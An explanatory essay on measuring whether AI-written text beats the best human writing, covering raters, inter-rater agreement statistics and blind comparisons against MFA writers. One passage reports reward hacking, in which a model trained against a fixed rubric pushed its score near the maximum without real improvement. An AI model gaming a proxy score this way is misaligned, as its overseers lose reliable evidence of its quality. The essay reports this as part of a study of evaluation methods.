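# Judging writing quality beyond the ability of human and model raters

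## What "better than any human writer" could mean

Large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text, now produce stories, essays, explanations and advertisements. In some tests, readers have preferred their work to work by people. Chess programs have been clearly better than every human player since the 2000s, but people do not agree on what would show that a language model writes better than every human writer.

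### The contrast with chess

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that both players accept. The Elo system calculates each player's rating from many such results, so nobody has to judge the moves. A rating rises with wins and falls with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's strength. The blog post *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at 1500, the best human at 2837 and the best chess programs at about 3700.

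Chess engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists the top engine for chess with shuffled starting positions at 4101, give or take 8 points, after 6,418 games. Handicap games connect such ratings to human play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the project's engine, starting without one of its rooks, scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. With the same handicap in slow games, it performed only at the level of a good master, which shows how much of its advantage depends on speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harsher handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters played it in a series of fast games, and only Jeffery Xiong came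 out ahead, by 20 to 14.

Writing has nothing like this. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, notes that two authors can write different and equally valid stories from the same prompt. No answer key ranks such stories, so researchers ask people to judge them. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, calls human evaluation the gold standard but also describes it as slow and expensive, with little agreement among evaluators. The rest of a chess game can expose a grandmaster's misjudgment of a position, but when a panel misjudges a story, its verdict is still the result.

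A rater is a person or model that scores a text or picks the better of two. The second task is called a pairwise comparison. Many newspaper readers have made one in a New York Times quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, which set human passages beside AI passages and asked which read better. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) notes that the passages were short and isolated, so none of them had to stay coherent over any length. We therefore can't learn much about novels from readers' choices in the quiz.

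Language models can also rate writing. A model prompted to score or compare texts is called an LLM judge. A reward model is trained specifically to rate texts, often using records of human choices between them, and developers use its scores to train another model to write. Both may use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria.

A verifier determines whether an output succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion of its quality. The rules of chess and programs that check mathematical proofs are both verifiers. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, the first being that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Most writing lacks this property, so researchers measure a proxy that they hope tracks quality, such as votes or sales. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that all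 measures of AI capability have the same problem, because each measures something related to capability but clearly not identical with it.

### Three claims about one explanation

Suppose a hospital wants a 400-word explanation of a screening test for people who have just tested positive. Of every 1,000 people screened, 10 have the disease. The test comes back positive for 9 of them and for 89 of the 990 healthy people. So 98 people test positive, and 9 of them, about one in eleven, are ill. A frightened patient may well think the chance of being ill is far higher. A language model writes one version of the explanation, and the best medical writers the hospital can find write others.

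The preference claim is that readers choose the system's text over the best human text. Evidence for it would be blind pairwise comparisons in which patients pick the system's version over the strongest human version clearly more than half the time.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance by comparing average errors. The "strong" grade requires the system's average error to be no larger than that of the single best human. The "super-strong" grade compares the system with a composite person, who gives on each question the answer of whichever human did best on that question. For the hospital, strong would mean beating the best medical writer over many explanations. Super-strong would mean beating the best explanation that anyone can write of each test, including the one by the specialist who has spent thirty years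 on it. A trial against a dozen writers supports a claim only about those writers. Cunningham's formulas also measure error against a correct answer, and there is none when readers merely prefer one text to another.

The effect claim is that the system's text produces a specified, measurable outcome in readers better than any human text does. The hospital chooses the outcome beforehand, such as the share of patients who can state after reading that about one in eleven people who test positive has the disease. It then randomly assigns patients different versions and counts the correct answers. Patients don't have to like the text or notice anything special about it. The count measures only that outcome and is still a proxy for a good explanation, since a patient can get the number right and still miss the follow-up appointment.

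One of these claims can be true without the other. A warm, fluent version might win the votes but leave its readers convinced that they are ill. It might also contain a false number. Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a patient choosing between two explanations is unlikely to check either one.

The hidden-quality claim is that a text is better in ways no available rater can perceive. Suppose patients and doctors split evenly between the system's version and the best human one, readers of each version do equally well on the question, and the developer still maintains that the system's version is superior. The even split doesn't support the developer, because two equally good texts would also produce it. Indirect evidence could, but it may turn the claim into a different one. If readers of the system's version turned out, a year later, to have kept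 more of their follow-up appointments, that would support an effect claim. If somebody explained the supposed difference to the doctors, who then spotted it in new pairs without knowing which text was which, and preferred it, that would support a preference claim.

Something like the second route exists in chess with AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in its games that human games lack. The researchers extracted new concepts from the program, checked that another AI agent could learn them, and then worked with four of the world's top grandmasters to see whether people could understand and apply them. The grandmasters didn't have to certify that AlphaZero played well, because its results had already shown that. A developer with a supposedly superior leaflet has no such results to start from.

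### Recognising what one could not write

Human raters can, up to a point, certify writing better than any human could produce, because judging is usually easier than making. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on how people might supervise capable AI systems, gives the example of smartphones, which buyers can easily compare but could not build. It also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and a dozen to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the reviewers are, because most submissions are rejected, and two committees that rejected most papers at random would also agree often. Researchers therefore prefer kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement.

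Cunningham attributes the asymmetry to tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but can't consciously access. He compares it to memory, where people recognise a word they have seen much more reliably than they recall it. A writer may recognise the right sentence but be unable to produce it. A system that has learned from people's judgments can search for the sentences those judgments favour. Cunningham's main example is a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human evaluations of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the raters had explicit criteria, while the human summarisers, as far as he can tell, had no incentive to meet them. The model therefore outperformed people who may not have known they were being judged on those criteria.

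*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable version of the idea. Let *G* be the average quality of a single text from a model, and *V*(*N*) the average quality of the text that the same model picks as the best of its *N* attempts. The model has a "generation-verification gap" if *V*(*N*) > *G* for some *N*. In the experiment, two small models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair of their own stories and kept the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the chosen stories with unselected ones. The chosen stories won more than half the time from *N* = 2 upward, the win rate rose with *N*, and the larger of the two small models gained more. Quality was measured by GPT-5.2's judgments, so the experiment shows that weak models can recognise what a stronger rater likes.

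The hospital could do the same with a person as the judge, by asking the system for fifty versions and having a careful doctor choose the best. The winner may be better than anything the doctor or any colleague could have written, and the doctor would be able to tell.

This stops working when all fifty drafts look equally good to the doctor. The choice among them is then random, and another five hundred drafts of the same sort add nothing. Training on the doctor's choices does not help either, since pairs on which the doctor is guessing carry no information about which text is better. Training can still pick up the rater's quirks, however. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric, its score climbed almost to the maximum while its win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. Researchers call it reward hacking when a proxy score rises without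 a matching improvement in quality.

Their own method uses pairwise comparisons and adds a new criterion every 100 training steps, so the model has less time to exploit any one of them. With GPT-5.2 judging again, its win rate against the original model was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. Human raters preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The original was a small model, so these results don't bear on the best human writers. The judge must also still be able to apply each added criterion.

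Buyers in ordinary markets have the same problem. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* mentions nutritional supplements, which are often of poor quality and which buyers cannot assess without laboratory equipment. It also leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it when the judge gets no feedback from the real world, as is normal for someone rating a short story.

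### Liu's doubt about a shared standard

Andy Liu wrote *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* in 2025, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an excerpt from a new model's fiction and readers disagreed about whether it was good. Liu doubts that there is "some latent rubric all humans share" that a developer could discover and train towards, because people want different and often conflicting things from fiction. Letting everyone vote would at best reveal what the median reader likes.

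Liu also doubts the median reader's judgment, including his own. The excerpt was metafiction, fiction about its own making, and he had trouble telling whether it was good because he had read little metafiction and disliked most of what he had read. Few people know any one genre well. Choosing experts is also difficult, because people who work on language models may want the models to succeed and many writers have a livelihood to protect.

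A claim that readers prefer a system's writing applies only to the readers who were tested, and even for them an average can mislead. A 60% win rate might mean that every reader chooses the system's texts about 60% of the time, or that 60% of readers always choose them and the rest never do. If tastes conflict, no single story will please everyone, though a system that wrote a different story for each reader might come closer than a novelist can.

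*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* illustrates Liu's point about unpractised readers. It describes a friend of the author who was often torn between the human and AI passages in the New York Times quiz. The author's technical reading of the excerpts, including one from the novel *Blood Meridian*, finds much more skill in the human ones. This reading is weaker evidence because it was not blind. Even if it is right, it shows only that one rater saw quality that another missed. That is a reason to choose raters carefully, but it doesn't support claims about quality that nobody can see.

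Liu's argument mostly doesn't apply to the effect claim. Patients who disagree about whether an explanation is charming can still all be right, or all be wrong, about the one-in-eleven figure. Doctors may disagree about what the hospital should measure, since one may care most about whether patients understand and another about whether they stay calm, but once the hospital has decided, taste doesn't affect the count.

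Liu's argument weakens the hidden-quality claim most. If readers share no standard, a text that is "better" in a way none of them perceives must be better by a standard none of them holds. Chess avoids this problem because winning is the standard, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. Liu does suggest a partial solution for writing, in which experts rate along specific dimensions, models may learn to do the same, and readers look for work that scores well on the dimensions they care about. This would give the hidden-quality claim some content again but narrow it. A hospital, for example, could investigate whether a text is clearer about risk in a way no rater has noticed.

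### Manheim's doubt about measurement

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, worries about cases where a standard exists but people can't apply it reliably. He writes that grandmasters in 1970 could have graded the moves of chess programs, and the grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s this would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters approved of were not always the ones that won. Ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can be ranked by playing each other.

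Most fields have no such way around the problem. If a program finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one, a test based on radiologists' labels counts the finding as wrong, and people discover the test's mistake only if they check which patients later fell ill. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked mistaken to them, and nobody would learn that it was the better one. Manheim makes an exception for self-driving cars, because anyone can count their accidents.

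Fiction and essays have no rules that determine a winner, as chess does. When two systems each write a story, a rater still has to read both and choose the better one, and that rater has the usual limits.

This matters less for the preference claim than it might seem. If patients choose the system's explanation 80% of the time, then they prefer it, and no deeper fact could show that they don't. Manheim's argument does change how to interpret a loss. A version that patients or doctors vote down might still inform people better, just as the rejected prescription might still have cured them. The effect claim could therefore be true even though the preference claim is false.

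A claim about a text's effect on readers can be checked by counting outcomes, as with accidents, but the measure can saturate. Manheim notes that people and AI systems both often get perfect scores on the hardest mathematics and programming contests, so the scores don't show which is stronger. Similarly, if 99 in 100 patients answer a question correctly after reading the best human explanation, no other text can do much better on that question, and the hospital needs a harder one to detect an improvement.

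Manheim gives good reason to think that hidden quality could exist, but no reason to believe that any particular text has it. His medical examples also depend on a fact that exists whether or not anyone sees it, namely whether the patient has a tumour. An explanation of a screening test involves a few such facts, including what its readers believe afterwards and what they go on to do. It is hard to name a comparable fact for a short story.

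## Choosing readers and measuring how far they agree

There is no outcome to count that would show which of two short stories is better, so a tester has to ask readers. The choice of readers can decide the result. Ordinary readers and more experienced ones have rated the same stories and reached opposite conclusions about whether people or language models wrote better.

### Hume's qualified judges

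In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume starts from two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty exists in the reader's mind and not in the poem, so a thousand readers can each feel differently about it without any of them being mistaken. The second is that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton sounds as foolish as saying a molehill is as high as a mountain.

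Hume's answer is that some readers are better equipped to judge than others. In a story he borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls this ability to notice small things delicacy, and says a good judge of writing needs it, along with practice, experience of comparing many works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. The "joint verdict" of such judges is his standard of taste, and he expects the works they admire to last, as Homer's have.

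Several of these conditions can be turned into rules for a test. Hume wants judges to read an important work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and florid writing can please at first and then grow tiresome. A rater paid a fixed fee per story has little reason to read it twice. Hume also wants judges to set aside friendship or hostility towards the author, which is a reason to hide from raters whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

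Even qualified judges will not agree about everything. Hume thinks a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that some readers prefer concise prose and others ornate. He calls such differences blameless. An excellent panel could therefore split over two good stories without anyone having judged badly.

### The circularity objection

Critics of Hume complain that he defines good writing as what good judges approve, and good judges as those who approve good writing. A tester faces the same problem when hiring experts. If the tester picks people because they admire a certain kind of literary fiction, their votes for it prove very little about its quality.

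*Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) reviews the main replies. Peter Kivy argued that we can check most of the five qualities without deciding which works are good. We can see whether people reason well or hold grudges, for example, and Kivy thought we could infer delicacy of taste from a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor accepts the point about reasoning and prejudice but not the one about delicacy, since emotionally sensitive people may still miss a great deal in a poem. Jeffrey Wieand replied that true judges could exist even if we had no way to identify them. That may be so, but we couldn't recruit them for a panel. James Noxon thought the circle accurately described how connoisseurs preserve masterpieces and earn their reputation by appreciating them. Windsor objects that this explains how some people's taste came to be respected without showing that it deserves to be.

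Windsor's own answer relies on the test of time. If a work has pleased many generations in many countries, we can call it good without asking a panel. We can then draw modest rules from such works about what counts as a merit or a fault, and use those rules to identify who notices things that others miss. He imagines two visitors looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's far hand is too large. The other, who had not noticed, agrees that it is a fault and has to concede that the first has the sharper eye.

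A tester could adapt this by damaging an admired story in one place and seeing which candidate raters find the damage. That would screen raters without asking what they think of the system's work. However, it would show only that they can find the kinds of faults the tester already understands, and a story a model has just written is too new to have stood the test of time.

The test of time can also fail, as it did with Caravaggio, who was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a regress in using a list of qualities to identify good critics, because somebody must still judge whether a particular critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. Windsor doubts that one list suits every art, and suggests that there may be separate "worlds" of taste, each with its own good judges.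 On that view, experienced readers of crime fiction must judge a claim to write the best crime fiction, and their verdict doesn't extend to lyric poetry.

### Agreement as the measure

Psychologists often measure creativity by how far judges agree. In Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, a product counts as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) set out the procedure in *Consensual Assessment*. The judges must know the kind of work involved, though they need not be good at producing it. They work alone, see the pieces in different random orders, and receive no training or criteria. They compare the pieces with each other rather than with the greatest works in the field. If their ratings reach a reliability of about 0.70, the researcher averages them.

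The main argument for this is that strangers who cannot confer would be unlikely to agree unless they were responding to something in the texts. But they could agree closely because they all reward the wrong thing, such as long words. Hennessey and colleagues partly guard against this by having judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, to check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made" or "likeable". They still hold that, in this method, agreement among appropriate judges is equivalent to validity, so validity depends on which judges count as appropriate.

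Under the technique's definition, a qualified judge has expertise that matches or exceeds that of whoever made the work. Poets rating students' haiku easily meet this standard, but no human judge would meet it if a system wrote better than every human. People can recognise good work they could not produce, so a panel of human judges might still be right, but the definition would no longer give a reason to trust them.

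### Kappa

To see how kappa discounts chance agreement, suppose two readers, Ann and Ben, each read the same 100 pairs of stories, one by a system and one by a person, and choose the better story in each pair.

| | Ben chooses system | Ben chooses human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses system | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ann chooses human | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Ann chooses the system's story 60% of the time and Ben 70%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose the system's story in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both would choose the human one in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. So we would expect 54% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

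kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

The same 70% agreement can be barely better than chance. If Ann and Ben each chose the system's story 80 times, we would expect them to agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.06.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one side nearly always wins. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose the system's story in 95 of 100 pairs, and their five exceptions never coincide. They agree on 90 pairs, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is just below zero even though both overwhelmingly prefer the system. Kappa here reflects only whether they choose the same exceptions, so a tester should report the win rate beside it.

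### Averaging many readers

When readers give scores instead of choices, researchers often start from the average correlation between two readers, *r*, which serves as the reliability of a single reader. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from splitting each score into a part that all readers share and a part specific to one reader. The shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance, and the specific part for 1 − *r*. Averaging over *k* readers leaves the shared variance unchanged and reduces the rest to (1 − *r*)/*k*, provided the specific parts are unrelated. The shared fraction of the average's variance is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges to the formula.

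Six readers are enough for a reliability of 0.8 if *r* is 0.4 (2.4 / 3), but it takes 36 if *r* is 0.1 (3.6 / 4.5).

For writing, *r* can be low even among educated readers. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them apply their own standards. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. The median correlation between readers, 0.31, is more informative, because with 53 readers a single unusual judgment can add to the number of different grades a paper receives. By the formula, the combined grades of nine such readers would have a reliability of 0.8.

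A reliability of 0.8 or 0.9 means that another panel of the same size and kind would produce much the same averages, but not that the averages are correct. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems, which other students had written in about ten minutes each. The students' averages had a reliability of 0.935, higher than the poets' 0.832, but only because there were more students. Working backwards through the formula gives a reliability of about 0.12 for one student and about 0.3 for one poet.

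The students' and poets' average ratings correlated at only 0.22. Random error explains very little of this disagreement, because correcting for it in both averages raises the correlation only to about 0.24. The result may be unreliable, since the paper lists a highest student average of 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6, so something went wrong with the student data. The poems were also very short, and poetry may be a form that few students know well. But if the correlation is roughly right, recruiting another thousand students would have given a more precise estimate of what students like without bringing it closer to what the poets thought.

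Kaufman and colleagues don't conclude that the students were wrong. They point out that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may do better to ask ordinary filmgoers than critics.

### Crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons

Developers often collect judgments of model output from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' judgments with those of screened experts, using a dataset of 10,461 pairwise comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair. The study does not analyze creative writing separately.

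The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 cases where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. In those cases, the two groups still gave different answers 23.6% of the time, counting ties as answers, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged the same items, the two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of comparable cases.

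Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because cases on which everyone in a pool agrees are probably the easier ones. For the whole dataset, the figure is 2.5% if a split pool counts as a tie and 29.8% under the rule Jha used for the ranking. Given how often two experts disagree, two separate pairs of experts would sometimes choose opposite winners too, so we can't attribute the whole 9.2% to expertise. Jha doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

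Jha ranked the six models by win rate and got the same order from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers'. The order can stay the same even when individual labels differ, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons. If experts reverse nine of these 100, five against A and four in its favour, A still wins 59. In Jha's data, switching between experts and crowdworkers typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most neighbouring models in the ranking were further apart than that.

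The matching order was partly luck. Two of the models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimated that switching pools would move at least one model 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten and almost always with twenty, if the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates. A stable ranking of a few well-separated models is therefore little assurance that a close contest between the best system and the best human writer would have the same result with a different pool. If the contest compares one story with another, there is no averaging, and the choice of pool may decide the result.

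The choice of readers also matters when checking an LLM judge against human labels. All three models that Jha tried as judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

### What experienced readers valued in short stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) report the study in which readers reached opposite conclusions in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and had 431 stories after removing unsuitable entries. The expert raters were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not professional critics. Another 96 people from an online recruitment site rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each.

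On a five-point scale of creativity, the experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the models' stories 2.33. The ordinary readers gave the human stories 2.45 and the models' stories 3.65. The experts favoured stories that differed greatly in meaning from the others on the same prompt and, to a lesser extent, stories with varied wording and surprising turns. Ordinary readers gave higher scores to stories that used more different words, which were mostly the longer stories, and lower scores to stories that were unusual for their prompt.

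Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complicated language creates an illusion of creativity for untrained readers. That could be right, but the experts had also read far more of the stories, rating all 431 while the ordinary readers averaged about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, and someone who has read hundreds of them will be tired of it in a way a newcomer can't be. Hume would have recognised this as the effect of comparison. Separating it from the effect of training would require ordinary readers to read all 431 stories too.

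The experts' scores may also reflect prejudice against machine writing. The experts didn't know who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary readers, so they could have marked down the stories they thought were machine-written. Because the stories came from models that are now old, the scores are better evidence of how readers differ than of how well current systems write.

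### Carelessness, standards and taste

Readers may disagree because some are careless, because they apply different standards, or because they enjoy different things. Adding readers corrects only for carelessness, and a tester who collects a single judgment from each reader often can't tell why they disagree. Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in their grades was either random or peculiar to individual readers, but those two are hard to separate unless the same reader grades the same paper twice.

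To measure carelessness, a tester can repeat some pairs with the order of the texts reversed and count how often readers change their choice. The repeats need to be far enough apart that readers don't just remember their answers. Reversing the order also exposes readers who always pick the first text, a habit that biases the results unless the tester balances the order. Suppose readers repeat their own choice 90% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time. If they all had the same view and were equally careless, the two figures would be about the same, so something other than carelessness must cause most of the disagreement.

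When readers have different standards, they form groups whose members grade consistently and agree with each other but not with other groups. One group may care most about an essay's ideas and another about its grammar. Diederich and colleagues looked for such groups with factor analysis, a method that finds readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five "schools of thought" alongside a substantial core of agreement. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply follow profession, and hiring one lawyer and one scientist would not guarantee a good mix of standards on a panel.

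An average over such groups depends on how many members of each the tester recruited. If 60% of a panel cares most about ideas and 40% about grammar, the average will tend to favor the writing with better ideas, and reversing the proportions can reverse the result. Agreeing on a standard beforehand removes much of this dependence. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with experts' ratings of them. Afterwards, the non-experts' ratings of new drawings correlated with the experts' at 0.91. This shows that people can learn to apply a standard, but not that the standard is good, which is why Amabile's technique normally forbids training.

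Differences of taste remain even when readers understand and can apply the same standard. Two people may agree that a story is spare, exact and cold, but only one of them may love it for that. Their disagreement should recur with other stories of the same kind, and it may vary with age, mood or favourite genre, as Hume thought. A tester can look for such differences by asking readers which text better meets a stated standard and, separately, which they would rather go on reading. If readers agree on the first question but keep disagreeing on the second, more training or care will not produce a single winner. The tester can still report which readers prefer each text, and how many.

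## Running a blind comparison with expert writers

Testing the preference claim requires a blind comparison, judged by the readers the tester has chosen. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran such a comparison between trained writers and three leading models of the day, and preregistered their hypotheses. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human prose at first. After the researchers trained a model on the complete works of each author it had to imitate, the same readers slightly preferred the model's prose. Ordinary readers thought the AI prose was better written both times.

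### The human opponents

Testing a claim to write better than anyone requires a comparison with the best living writers, but testers are usually limited to people they can recruit and pay. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, which grant the highest degree in creative writing. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Several have since won major fellowships or contracts with large publishers.

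The researchers argue that such people can stand in for expert writers in general because most of the 20 young fiction writers whom *The New Yorker* singled out in 2010 had an MFA. But most MFA graduates never make such a list, so the fact that many successful writers hold the degree doesn't show that people who hold it write like successful writers. The flat fee is another weakness because a writer who earns $75 whether or not readers like the excerpt has little incentive to please them, like the summarisers in Cunningham's example. A tester could instead offer a large prize to anyone who beats the system.

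The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence used more famous writers in an informal test on his blog, described in PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. He, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron each supplied a fantasy story of about 350 words, and Lawrence mixed these with four AI stories. The 964 people who voted rated the AI stories higher on average, and the top-rated story was also by AI. Lawrence pointed out that he and the other three are novelists, who probably don't consider very short fiction their best form. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a win over writers who specialize in stories of that length would be.

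### The brief

The expert writers and the model need the same assignment. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for passages in the manner of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. For each author, the brief contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one real passage. In the summary for Annie Ernaux, a daughter remembers the Sunday in June when her father tried to kill her mother, from the quarrel over lunch to the struggle in the cellar. For each author, three of the MFA writers wrote a version, which made 150 human excerpts.

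Both texts in a pair tell the same events, so readers can't choose one just for its plot. But the brief also means that writers don't have to decide what to write about. The researchers argue that the task still demands original choices of words, syntax, voice and framing, and so goes beyond pastiche. That's fair, but few writers would offer an imitation of Rushdie, written to someone else's outline, as their best work. Imitation may also suit a language model unusually well, since it has learned from far more styles than any person.

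In the first part of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the human writers, and each wrote one excerpt per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this in-context prompting, because the models worked only from the brief.

The second part used fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages, leaving out the passage that the test would use. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs in total.

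The fine-tuned models had therefore learned from everything the author had published, while the human writers were given 20 excerpts. The researchers regenerated any output that copied the author's text or left out part of the content, then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and lapses of logic. These differences don't matter if the aim is to find out what such a process can produce, but for a fair contest the human writers should have an editor too.

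### The length

Chakrabarty and colleagues limited excerpts to 450 words because an excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a longer work has to sustain, and because the models of the time could not keep a plot and its themes coherent over thousands of words. They expected later models to be able to do this.

The first reason is only partly convincing. A 100,000-word novel is as long as 222 of these excerpts, and a reader who enjoys a mannerism once may hate it after forty repetitions. Readers also can't tell from an excerpt whether an ending is worth the wait. Lawrence raised the same problem about his own test, saying that AI is most likely to sound human and stay consistent in short pieces.

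Longer tests are rare partly because they take so much reading. Comparing two 80,000-word novels takes as much reading as comparing about 180 pairs of 450-word excerpts. As a compromise, a tester with a fixed budget could use complete short stories of several thousand words, which at least have endings, and accept fewer votes.

### The readers

The 28 MFA writers also served as readers, though they never read their own excerpts. They knew the craft, but they were judging writers like themselves against competitors, and their programs may have taught them the same tastes as the human writers they judged. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

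Three MFA-trained readers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers for the prompted excerpts or 21 for the fine-tuned ones. For quality, they saw the two excerpts in random order and chose the better-written one. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt that came closer to its voice. This produced 10,920 judgments, half on quality and half on style.

Readers had to justify every choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons. The reasons also show what readers noticed. In one case, two of the three MFA-trained readers independently objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

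### From odds ratios to win rates

| Readers and AI text | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI win rate | Quality: kappa | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI win rate | Style: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| General, prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| MFA-trained, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
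| General, fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

An odds ratio of 1.87 looks like almost two votes for the AI excerpt to every one for the human excerpt, but the real margin is much smaller. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

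odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

To get the win rate from an odds ratio, we take the square root of the odds ratio and divide it by one plus that square root. For an odds ratio of 1.87, the square root is about 1.37, and 1.37 / 2.37 is 58%. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the same 58%, and their other win rates for fine-tuned text also fit the formula. We calculated the table's win rates for prompted text by applying the formula to their odds ratios.

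The conversion also makes the human writers' lead look smaller. The researchers describe the MFA-trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI writing as six- to eight-fold, but in votes it was less than three to one. That is still a wide margin. General readers preferred the AI writing, much as ordinary readers reversed the experts' verdict on the five-sentence stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected.

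Judging by the kappas, MFA-trained readers often favoured the same excerpt in a pair, whereas general readers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The general readers' 57% win rate for prompted text is still fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 59%, because it combines 2,850 votes. However, it reflects a slight overall preference for AI prose, with little agreement about which AI excerpts were better than the human ones.

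Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers, since their tastes vary. Some readers may also have been careless despite the checks. Random voting would pull a win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why general readers chose the fine-tuned excerpts 70% of the time. But careless readers could produce a false preference if they all chose the smoother text, and a low kappa doesn't rule that out.

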